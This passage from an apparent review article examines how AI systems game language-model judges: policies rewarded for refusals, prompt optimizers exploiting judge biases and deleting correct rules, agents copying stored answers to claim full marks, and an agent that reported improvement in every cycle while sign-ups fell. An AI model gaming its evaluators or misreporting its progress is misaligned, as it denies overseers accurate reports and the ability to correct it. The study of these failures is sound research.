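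Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Inherited weaknesses can't explain everything, because the tactics worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train any of the judges.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from short, medium and long reasoning by gpt-oss-120b. The judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge hacked it more severely than those trained with the medium one, and only policies trained with the long-reasoning judge reached the very high reference scores on average. Those scores came from refusals, so they don't show that longer reasoning makes a judge safer.

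### What a stronger judge buys

gpt-oss-120b had a low and steady exploitation rate as the training judge of Mahmoud and colleagues, and it gave top marks to refusals in the experiment of Liu and colleagues. The length of training may explain part of the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues' main policy trained for about 475 steps, and the refusals paid off only after 700 or more. Steps in the two experiments don't represent the same amount of training, but a steady rate in a short run is weak evidence about a longer one.

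Rubrics might also have kept gpt-oss-120b from rewarding refusals. A refusal can't easily meet a criterion that requires the 30-day deadline, but a judge giving a general score from 0 to 9 can rate the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics only to a non-reasoning judge, so it is unknown whether a reasoning judge with a good rubric would have rejected the refusals.

In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, quality fell less with a stronger judge. The overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model. A judge that never misread a criterion would still reward the reply with the invented fine unless the rubric were changed, because the current rubric gives more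 weight to mentioning the court than to avoiding a false statement.

A stronger judge also isn't necessarily independent of the training judge. If the training judge has learned from the reference judge, or shares its weaknesses, both can give high scores to the same exploit. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1 all gave high scores to the policy that refused, and the researchers discovered the refusals by reading the answers.

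## What happens when an optimizer rewrites prompts to raise a judge's score?

The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b came from training a policy's weights. A loop that rewrites only the prompt can exploit a judge's errors too.

Most prompt optimizers repeat the same loop:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of questions and have the judge score the answers.
2. Collect the answers that scored badly, with any comments from the judge.
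3. Ask a language model to work out what went wrong and edit the prompt.
4. Run the edited prompt and score it in the same way.
5. Keep the edited prompt if it scores higher, and start again.

Suppose replies to the tenant lose points because they don't mention small-claims court. The model adds the line "Mention small-claims court if the landlord refuses to pay" to the prompt, and tenants get better advice. The loop can also add an instruction to sound confident, as in the earlier example, if that raises the score.

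### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a current method of this kind. GEPA shows the rewriting model the full record of a few attempts, including reasoning, tool calls, scores and any text that explains a score, such as a list of failed criteria. It first tests each new prompt on three questions. If the prompt beats its predecessor there, GEPA runs it on a larger validation set.

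GEPA also keeps several candidate prompts. A prompt can remain a candidate if it has the best score on at least one validation question, and prompts that lead on more questions are more likely to be chosen for the next rewrite. This stops the search from using its whole budget on one early success. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

On six tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average test score from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on competition maths, scoring 38.0 against GEPA's 32.0.

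These results provide little evidence about optimizing against a judge, because most of the scores came from known answers or fixed requirements. The maths problems have correct answers, one retrieval task has a list of documents to find, and an instruction-following task has requirements such as "answer only with yes or no". The exception is a task in which a model rewrites a user's question to remove personal information before sending it to an outside model. Its score combines response quality with how much personal information leaks. *PAPILLON* (2024), which introduced the task, uses a language-model judge to measure the leakage.

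### Three failures in a field study

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's September 2026 field report, describes several months of running such loops in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. In three of the failures, the score improved for a different reason each time.

In one loop, an agent had to flag faulty contract clauses and explain its reasons, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard phrases. The optimizer found this weakness, although nothing in the edit history pointed to it, and rewrote the prompt so that the agent started every explanation with a preamble full of those phrases. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more accurate at finding faulty clauses. The original 23.1% may have been too low, because the judge had also failed a correct explanation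 that lacked a standard phrase.

Another loop tuned the instructions of a judge that rated qualities of code from 1 to 5, to reduce the average distance between the judge's ratings and a set of reference ratings. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge responded with prose that contained no ratings. When the program that read the replies found no ratings, it filled in a 3 for every quality. The average distance fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric.

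For example, if experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, a constant rating of 3 is off by 0.67 on average. A judge that reads the code and rates them 4, 5 and 4 is off by 1.33.

The third failure began with a bug in the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels. If a certain string was missing from a record, the software labelled the clause as compliant, whatever the reviewer had written. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the agent correctly flagged this. But the agreement had been labelled compliant, so the judge counted the flag as a false alarm. The optimizer responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

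Only the preamble exploited a mistake by the judge. The placeholder won because of a fallback in the parser, and the tax rules disappeared because the judge correctly applied a bad label, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented either problem.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of changes, including stricter definitions and score caps for code with known defects, didn't raise exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its scores. The judge matched the reference ratings on five more of the 54 codebases than in the previous round, and on three more than at the start. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

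### The guardrails and what got past them

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise the loop and not have the final say. The resulting system has four main defences:

- It separates the roles. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. Only a coordinator can run tests or change the prompt.
- Mechanical checks reject a draft that adds more than one example or, usually, more than two edits. They also reject drafts that tell the agent to read files or run commands, or that change the required output format. These rejections stand even if the Teacher approves the draft.
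- In suites of at least 20 cases, the coordinator holds some back. The models that propose and review edits never see them.
- Some cases have a reference answer that no honest system would give. A perfect score then triggers an audit.

The impossible cases began as an accident. A contract suite contained a case that required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Some runs passed all 47 cases, including this one, because the agent had found saved result files and copied the expected answers. Without access to files, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases.

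Over about 50 rounds of editing, the defences were triggered 13 times. Six of these cases involved edits that had passed the mechanical checks and that the Teacher had approved, but that lowered the pass rate when the coordinator ran the tests. One lowered it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 cases also include the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

Rerunning the tests catches edits that lower the score, but the preamble of standard terms raised it. That edit could be short, contain no examples and leave the output format unchanged. It would probably also raise the score on held-out cases, because the same judge grades them. Wahi lists held-out cases as a defence against such edits, but they catch an edit only if it doesn't raise the score on new cases. Similarly, held-out labels can't expose a labelling bug that affects them too. None of the mechanical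 checks tests whether a deleted rule was correct.

The Teacher is itself a language-model judge. When it rejects a draft, the drafting model gets up to three attempts and has access to the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to what the Teacher accepts.

The field report has one author and relies on data and software that outsiders can't examine. All the models came from one family, each pass rate came from a single run, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases. Wahi's best evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases comes from a suite of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 held-out ones. The report is useful as a record of what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often these failures occur or how much better the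 loop works with the guardrails than without them.

### How much of the gain carries over to new questions?

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this more carefully. They used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report with a wrong answer scored zero. Otherwise, its score depended on working links, numbered citations, and the verdicts of two small judges on whether each cited page was relevant and supported the claim.

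GEPA had 24 training questions and 24 validation questions. The test set had 500 questions, and no topic appeared in more than one set. The best of seven prompts raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202, but raised the test score by 0.079. In a second run, the validation gain was 0.290 and the test gain was 0.130. In a third, they were 0.147 and 0.112. The test score rose in all three runs, but each time by less than the validation score.

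Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key, a list of training questions with their answers and sources. GEPA's published instructions for the rewriting model may encourage this, because they call for including niche facts about the task in the prompt. The validation questions were on other topics, so the answer key is unlikely to explain the inflated validation score. It didn't help on the training questions either. The prompt gained 0.089 on training topics whose answers it contained and 0.090 on the other training topics. The original prompt already got 92% of the training questions right, so an answer key had little to add.

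Lumer and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to selection. With only 24 questions and a judge whose scores vary, the prompt with the highest validation score is likely to have scored well partly by chance. This is the winner's curse again, applied to prompts instead of answers.

The kind of feedback also affected the results. When the rewriting model received separate comments on links, relevance and support, the score on 120 held-out questions rose by 0.075. With only an overall score as feedback, the validation score rose by 0.040 but the held-out score fell by 0.021. Each figure is an average of only two runs. Scoring every answer three times did not improve the held-out gain.

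The test set shows whether a gain carries over to new topics, but the same judges scored it, so it can't show whether their scores were right. One of the researchers checked 45 verdicts on factual support by hand and agreed with 80% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge had been too lenient. Lumer and colleagues also had a judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.8, score 12 of the test tasks. The gain there was 0.129, compared with 0.069 with the original judges. This is encouraging, but 12 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

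### Does a prompt tuned for one judge please another?

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of optimization on Swiss law exam questions. It uses ProTeGi, an older method in which a model criticizes a prompt's failures and edits the prompt. The optimization ran for six rounds, using 60 questions to find failures and another 240 to choose between prompts. The test set had 2,541 questions.

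They tuned prompts for four models, once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored every prompt. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model answering | Tuned on lenient judge: lenient score | Tuned on lenient judge: strict score | Tuned on strict judge: strict score | Tuned on strict judge: lenient score |
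|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

All eight prompts also raised the score from the judge that was not used for tuning. The four prompts tuned on the strict judge gained 0.2 to 1.8 points less with the lenient judge than with the strict one. Of the four tuned on the lenient judge, two gained less with the strict judge and two gained more. For three of the four models, tuning on the lenient judge raised the strict judge's score more than tuning on the strict judge did.

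Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback was mostly about material that answers should have left out, and the optimizer responded with narrow rules, such as how to treat the taxation of one type of partnership. When the lenient judge's feedback identified what was missing, the optimizer wrote general outlines for a legal answer. The researchers recommend tuning prompts with lenient judges, but two judges are too few to support that advice, since Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differ in more than strictness. Each prompt also came from a single run.

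The researchers also read the answers to ten questions with especially large gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were longer, and neither judge penalized the extra length. Either better legal reasoning or a tendency of both judges to score longer answers higher would produce results like those in the table.

Combining judges didn't help much either. For one model, the researchers tuned a prompt on the lowest score from a panel of judges. The panel's score rose by 0.79 points, and DeepSeek-V3's own score fell by 0.78.

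### Are readable prompts easier to check?

Readable prompts make some problems easy to spot. A person who compares two versions will notice that the rubric is gone. Lumer and colleagues could count words to measure how much of their prompt was an answer key.

But the most noticeable part of a prompt may not be what changed the score. The answer key was the most suspicious part of the prompt in that experiment, but it didn't raise the score. The validation score was exaggerated because the winning prompt was chosen from several using a small sample, which a reader can't detect from the prompt's text. Optimized prompts can also grow too long to review quickly, as when the agent's two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611.

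A harmless-looking line can also have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompt additions that made a model worse at maths without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt contained remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the prompt instead of filling in a number. A reviewer would find the remarks odd but would be unlikely to predict such a large drop.

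Even an instruction's position in the prompt can matter. In Wahi's field report, an agent without file access kept trying to open files until it ran out of time on four test cases. Adding an instruction not to open files fixed two of the cases when it came after an older instruction to read a file. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it came first and explicitly took priority.

The preamble of standard terms shows why Wahi wants developers to measure changes in behaviour and not just count edits. A lawyer might approve the preamble, since lawyers do use standard terms, and could not tell from its wording that the judge overvalues them. The problem shows up only in a separate measurement, the agent's accuracy at finding faulty clauses, which did not improve.

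## What happens when an agent grades its own work?

In many agents, the same model writes an answer, reviews it, and decides whether it is finished. Suppose an assistant has learned that a landlord has 60 days to return a tenant's deposit, when the law allows 30. It writes "60 days" in a draft, checks the draft against the same information, and finds no error.

A judge that makes different mistakes would catch many of these errors. Say the assistant is wrong on 20% of questions, and a judge from another developer is also wrong on 20%, but on an unrelated set. If the judge rejects every wrong answer to the questions it gets right, it wrongly approves at most 4% of all answers. An assistant that makes the same mistakes when reviewing as when writing wrongly approves the full 20%. Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between, because developers train them on much the same text.

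A model can also misread the request the same way when it writes a draft and when it reviews it. If it takes a question about getting a deposit back as one about what the landlord may deduct, its review will check whether the draft covers deductions.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

A judge might also prefer its own text for reasons unrelated to the content. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, and the prompt did not reveal who wrote each one.

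A judge that usually prefers its own summaries isn't necessarily biased, because a strong model may write better ones, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. Panickssery and colleagues compared the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time. If both judges responded only to quality and agreed about it, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so at least one judge favours itself. The actual totals were above 100% for every pair of models.

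GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Fine-tuned models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, though they say a correlation can't prove it. In one test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name. Swapping made no clear difference on the other dataset or with Llama 2.

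The causation may also partly run the other way. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that stronger models tend to recognize their own text better, partly because they claim authorship of text they consider good.

Recent studies disagree about how large self-preference is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it among twelve judges that graded with rubrics. The bias was stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own, and familiar wording couldn't fully explain it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. But the judges in that experiment assessed models' choices rather than their prose, so there was no writing style to recognize. Labels that named the author still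 biased the judges.

Hiding the author's name does little to reduce bias when the judge responds to the text itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own. A developer who replaces self-review with review by another model from the same family may therefore gain very little independence.

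When a model rewrites a text and then judges it, it can favor the text because more of it is now the model's own writing. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text towards what the refining model would have written itself. Accuracy of meaning improved less, and less consistently. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which self-refinement made text more fluent but strengthened the model's preference for its own outputs.

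### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

Taste matters less when a question has one right answer, but a model still has to notice that its own answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and answered again in light of the review. The table shows accuracy before and after two rounds of review on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

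| Model | Arithmetic, first answer | Arithmetic, after reviews | Everyday knowledge, first answer | Everyday knowledge, after reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every figure fell, though the drops of one or two points for the GPT-4 models could be due to chance because those tests used only 200 questions each. Other wordings of the review prompt didn't help.

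The arithmetic of reviewing works against a model that is already good. Let $c$ be the share of first answers that are right, $u$ the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and $v$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-c)\,u-c\,v$$

GPT-4 answers 95.5% of arithmetic problems correctly on its first try, so reviewing its own answers raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 21 times the share of right answers it makes wrong. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the arithmetic problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

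Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions, and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 85.5%. But each question has five options, so two random guesses among the other four would fix half of the wrong answers. Guessing would have taken GPT-3.5 to about 88% and GPT-4 to 91%.

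Other reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, an earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the original request, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

A loop also produces more answers than a single attempt, and extra attempts can help by themselves. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debating arithmetic problems scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, but a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites more recent work in which simply prompting again could explain gains that others had credited to critique.

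These models date from 2023, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and such models often check and revise their work before they reply. The known answers provide outside feedback during training, so the model may have learned which kinds of checking lead to right answers. This advantage is less certain on tasks where nobody could supply a right answer during training.

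According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new refinement system bases its critique on something outside the model, such as running code, retrieved documents or a solver. They also describe newer work in which unaided review still has some value when the model revisits explicit requirements it can check. For example, a model can reliably notice that a reply omits small-claims court by rereading it, but it won't learn that way that the deadline is 30 days.

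### Five rounds of essay editing

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a task with no right answer. They had a model revise 23 human-written personal essays for college applications over five rounds. In each round, the model first acted as the judge, scoring the essay and suggesting changes, and then as the author, rewriting it. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, always using the same model for both roles.

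The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, with an overall score from 1 to 10. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds of their dialogue, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays for each model. Two kinds of outside reader scored the essays with the same rubric:

- 23 people with a background in the humanities, three for each essay. Nobody saw more than one version of the same essay in a sequence.
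- A second judge, which was the same model with no access to the dialogue and no influence on the rewriting.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters scored the original essays about equally. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one round or got worse in the last few.

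The second judge was also GPT-3.5, but its scores stayed close to the human ones. Using the same model in both roles therefore inflated the scores only when the judge also saw the dialogue.

The amount of dialogue mattered less than whether both roles saw the same part of it. Scores diverged clearly when author and judge each saw one earlier round, and more when each saw three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays in each combination, there may still be one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misinterpret the rubric in the same way.

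The experiment always used the same model as author and judge, so it can't show how much of the inflation came from a model grading its own work. A different model might also have inflated its scores if it had read the whole dialogue. After giving feedback that calls for more vivid detail, a judge may reward the next draft for adding some, whichever model wrote it.

GPT-4 also scored its essays too generously, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the inflation did less harm. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the effect, although comparing two models is weak evidence. Both models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* compares this effect to its own example, a preamble of standard legal phrases, but there an optimizer was rewriting prompts against a separate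 judge.

### Training on one's own verdicts

Training on a model's own verdicts builds its preferences into the weights. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Then they repeated the following steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
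2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The result is the model for the next round.

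Yuan and colleagues hoped that the judge would improve along with the answers, and its agreement with human rankings did rise. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 served as an outside judge and compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model's win rate also rose, from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows.

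The answers also got longer from round to round, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to reward length. Training on the best and worst of each four answers encourages this growth, because if the judge ranking them gives any credit for length, the best will tend to be longer than the worst. The model then learns to write more, so the next four answers are longer on average before the judge ranks them.

Length can grow in the same way when an outside reward model supplies the scores. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the model's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round and contained meaningless repetition. A length penalty prevented most of the growth. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which extends the self-rewarding method, also controls length. It also has the model judge its own judgments, which brought the model's verdicts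 closer to GPT-4's than self-rewarding training alone did.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers guarantees for training of this kind, but its reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer, not a written verdict. Under this reward, a model that usually writes "60 days" learns to write it more often. The guarantees don't cover a judge that reads an answer and can be misled by its wording.

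Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, also learned partly from its own comparisons. According to its technical report, the model ranked pairs of its answers against several rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, one rule barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and another barred them from explaining why they were good or how they had met the request. The second rule targets the kind of self-praise that earned full marks from Qwen3-32B in the rubric experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues. The developers also kept updating the judging model on tasks with verifiable results. They warn that their rubrics may still favour confident answers to uncertain questions.

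Math problems have answers that can be checked, so they can show what a model learns when it is trained on its own approval. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts about its solutions to grade-school math problems, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In one run, the share of solutions that the model approved rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share with the right answer went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Approval rose by a similar amount in two other runs and fell slightly in the remaining two, but accuracy hardly changed in any of the five.

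In the same run, the share of wrong solutions accepted by Qwen3-4B, a judge from another developer, also rose from 34.5% to 61.7%. When Qwen3-4B had to solve each problem before seeing the solution, it accepted only about 0.5% of the wrong ones, and that rate hardly changed when the policy trained against it. Solving first kept the score from inflating but didn't improve Gemma's arithmetic, since accuracy stayed between 21% and 26%. The method also needs a verifier that can solve the problem.

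### An agent that always reported progress

An agent that works for days has many more chances to approve its own mistakes, and each approved change becomes the starting point for the next. Park and Choi (2026) measured this in a small pilot, published as a preliminary draft titled *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*

The agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle it changed the page, the steps of the sign-up process or the marketing text, and claimed a result. A gate then either kept the change or restored the previous version. Park and Choi compared three gates, with three runs of six cycles each:

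- The agent's own claim decided.
- A stronger model decided after reading the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative edits that slow a page down.
- The measured number of sign-ups decided, and the gate kept a change only if the number rose.

The sign-ups came from simulated users. A program calculated the probability of signing up from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulated users and random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so any change in sign-ups came from a change in the site.

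The agent could not reach this program. The two ran in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. The program could read the website's files but not alter them. Before every run, Park and Choi had the agent try to fetch a secret string from the program's network and confirmed that the attempt failed. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

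The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

| What decided | Changes kept, of 18 | Kept changes that brought no gain | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In the last row, the zero and the absence of any decline from the peak are both true by definition. Sign-ups ended well above the starting average of 33.3 under all three gates, because the original site had obvious faults. In one run with the agent's own claim as the gate, removing two steps raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, a new headline and a clear button raised them to 95, and removing another step raised them to 104. The agent then added a customer testimonial and other standard marketing devices, and reported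 three more improvements while sign-ups fell to 91.

The stronger model's 44% means that four of the nine changes it kept lowered sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight changes that raised them. That is somewhat better than chance, but the sample is tiny. Keeping nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the eight good ones about a third of the time.

The judge's mistakes sounded reasonable. It approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The judge could not have learned from the files how much weight the simulated users gave to page size.

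Park and Choi tested this explanation with a task where success was visible. The site had to meet five stated requirements, such as having an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. The agent's own claims were still useless for deciding which changes to accept, because half of the changes it called improvements met no further requirement.

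A simulation can exaggerate the gap. Park and Choi chose how the simulated users would respond, and with other weights the testimonial might have helped. They reply that experts' plausible ideas often fail in real online experiments too, about two-thirds of the time by some reports. The experiment supports their point that a judge can't tell from a file what users will do, but the 44% figure is specific to this simulator, one agent and three runs.

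Sign-ups were also a flawed measure of whether a change was good. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose by 7, so the sign-up gate would have approved the change. The stronger model, acting as judge, had objected that this would only add unverified accounts. Its objection was counted as missing one of the three good changes, though a real business might well agree with it.

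The sign-up counts may not have helped the agent much. In three further runs, the agent saw only whether the gate had kept each change, not how many sign-ups there were. The average at the end was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Most of the benefit appears to have come from discarding bad changes.

### Where self-checking works

An agent that writes code can often run it, so its review depends much less on its own opinion. A failed test exposes an error even if the agent misunderstood the problem when both writing and reviewing the code. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was strongest where formal or automatic checks existed, as in code and mathematics, and weakest where a model relied on its own assessment.

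A judge that reads the agent's work can also help in such settings. Park and Choi cite *EvilGenie* (2025), in which a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking on programming tasks and hidden tests added little. This fits Park and Choi's result with the five visible requirements.

Some tasks with checkable outcomes are harder to judge from the record, though. Park and Choi also describe a 2026 study by Advani of agents that confidently declared failed tasks complete. The tasks had automatic checks, but no combination of five judges and five prompts could reliably detect the false claims. A record can show that the agent sent a command to change a booking without showing whether the booking changed.

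Tests also cover only part of what a program should do. According to Park and Choi, coding agents in *SpecBench* (2026) passed more of the visible tests than of the hidden ones, and the gap grew steeply with task length. Access to stored answers can also inflate reported scores. In Wahi's field study, agents that found such answers reported 100% success on six test suites where honest runs had scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

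### Accepted updates that make an agent worse

Even a test that never accepts a wrong answer can approve a series of harmful changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an agent that replaces itself whenever a new version scores higher on a test. The test score counts the tasks the agent solves within a time limit, while the true score counts every task it would solve with unlimited time.

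Suppose the original agent solves six tasks, all too slowly. Each new version solves one of them quickly but gets another wrong.

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The timed score rises with each update, so the test accepts every update, while the true score falls to half its starting value by the end. In general, with $2k$ tasks, version $i$ has a timed score of $i$ and a true score of $2k-i$, for $i$ from 0 to $k$. Moser and colleagues construct the programs directly. On a slow task, the program waits until just after the limit and then gives the right answer.

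Unlike a language-model judge, which can credit bad work, this test credits only correct answers. The timed score can therefore never exceed the true one, and the decline has to stop when the two meet. The harm comes entirely from good work that the test doesn't count. No part of the agent attempts deception either.

The proof shows that such a sequence can exist, but not that real agents tend to follow one. A time limit could plausibly lead to one, because an agent under time pressure may drop the careful steps that harder tasks need. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine updates and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, a limit long enough to include the slow answers would reveal the loss after the first update. It is not known how quickly the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

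## How can one tell that a rising score is real, and what limits the damage?

The agent with the time limit did better on its own test after every update, and only a longer test revealed the loss. Anyone who trains against a language-model judge needs a similar second measure of quality that has no influence on the training. The usual choices are a reference judge, human readers and exact checks.

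### Three kinds of independent evidence

A reference judge takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). If it comes from another model family, it should catch tricks that work only on the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as mistaken only if all three of their reference judges rejected it, so their exploitation rates are probably too low. They also say the panel may share failures with the judges it was checking. Shared failures can be serious. For example, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave top marks to refusals.

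New questions can't replace a new judge, because a trick that fools the first judge can work on any question. Wahi points out that a second judge grading the old questions can expose the trick but won't reveal that the system memorized the answers.

Human readers should compare answers from two checkpoints in random order, without knowing which is which. If readers really prefer the new checkpoint 55% of the time, it takes nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from no preference. Small samples can also miss rare faults, as in the trap example. Readers can overlook convincing errors, as the story and programming experiments showed, so they need sources and enough time to use them.

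An exact check works only for questions with known answers. For the tenant assistant, a program could extract the number of days from each reply and compare it with the legal deadline. It would reject a wrong answer such as "60 days", however polished the reply. But it would also pass a reply that gives the right deadline in the middle of three pages of padding.

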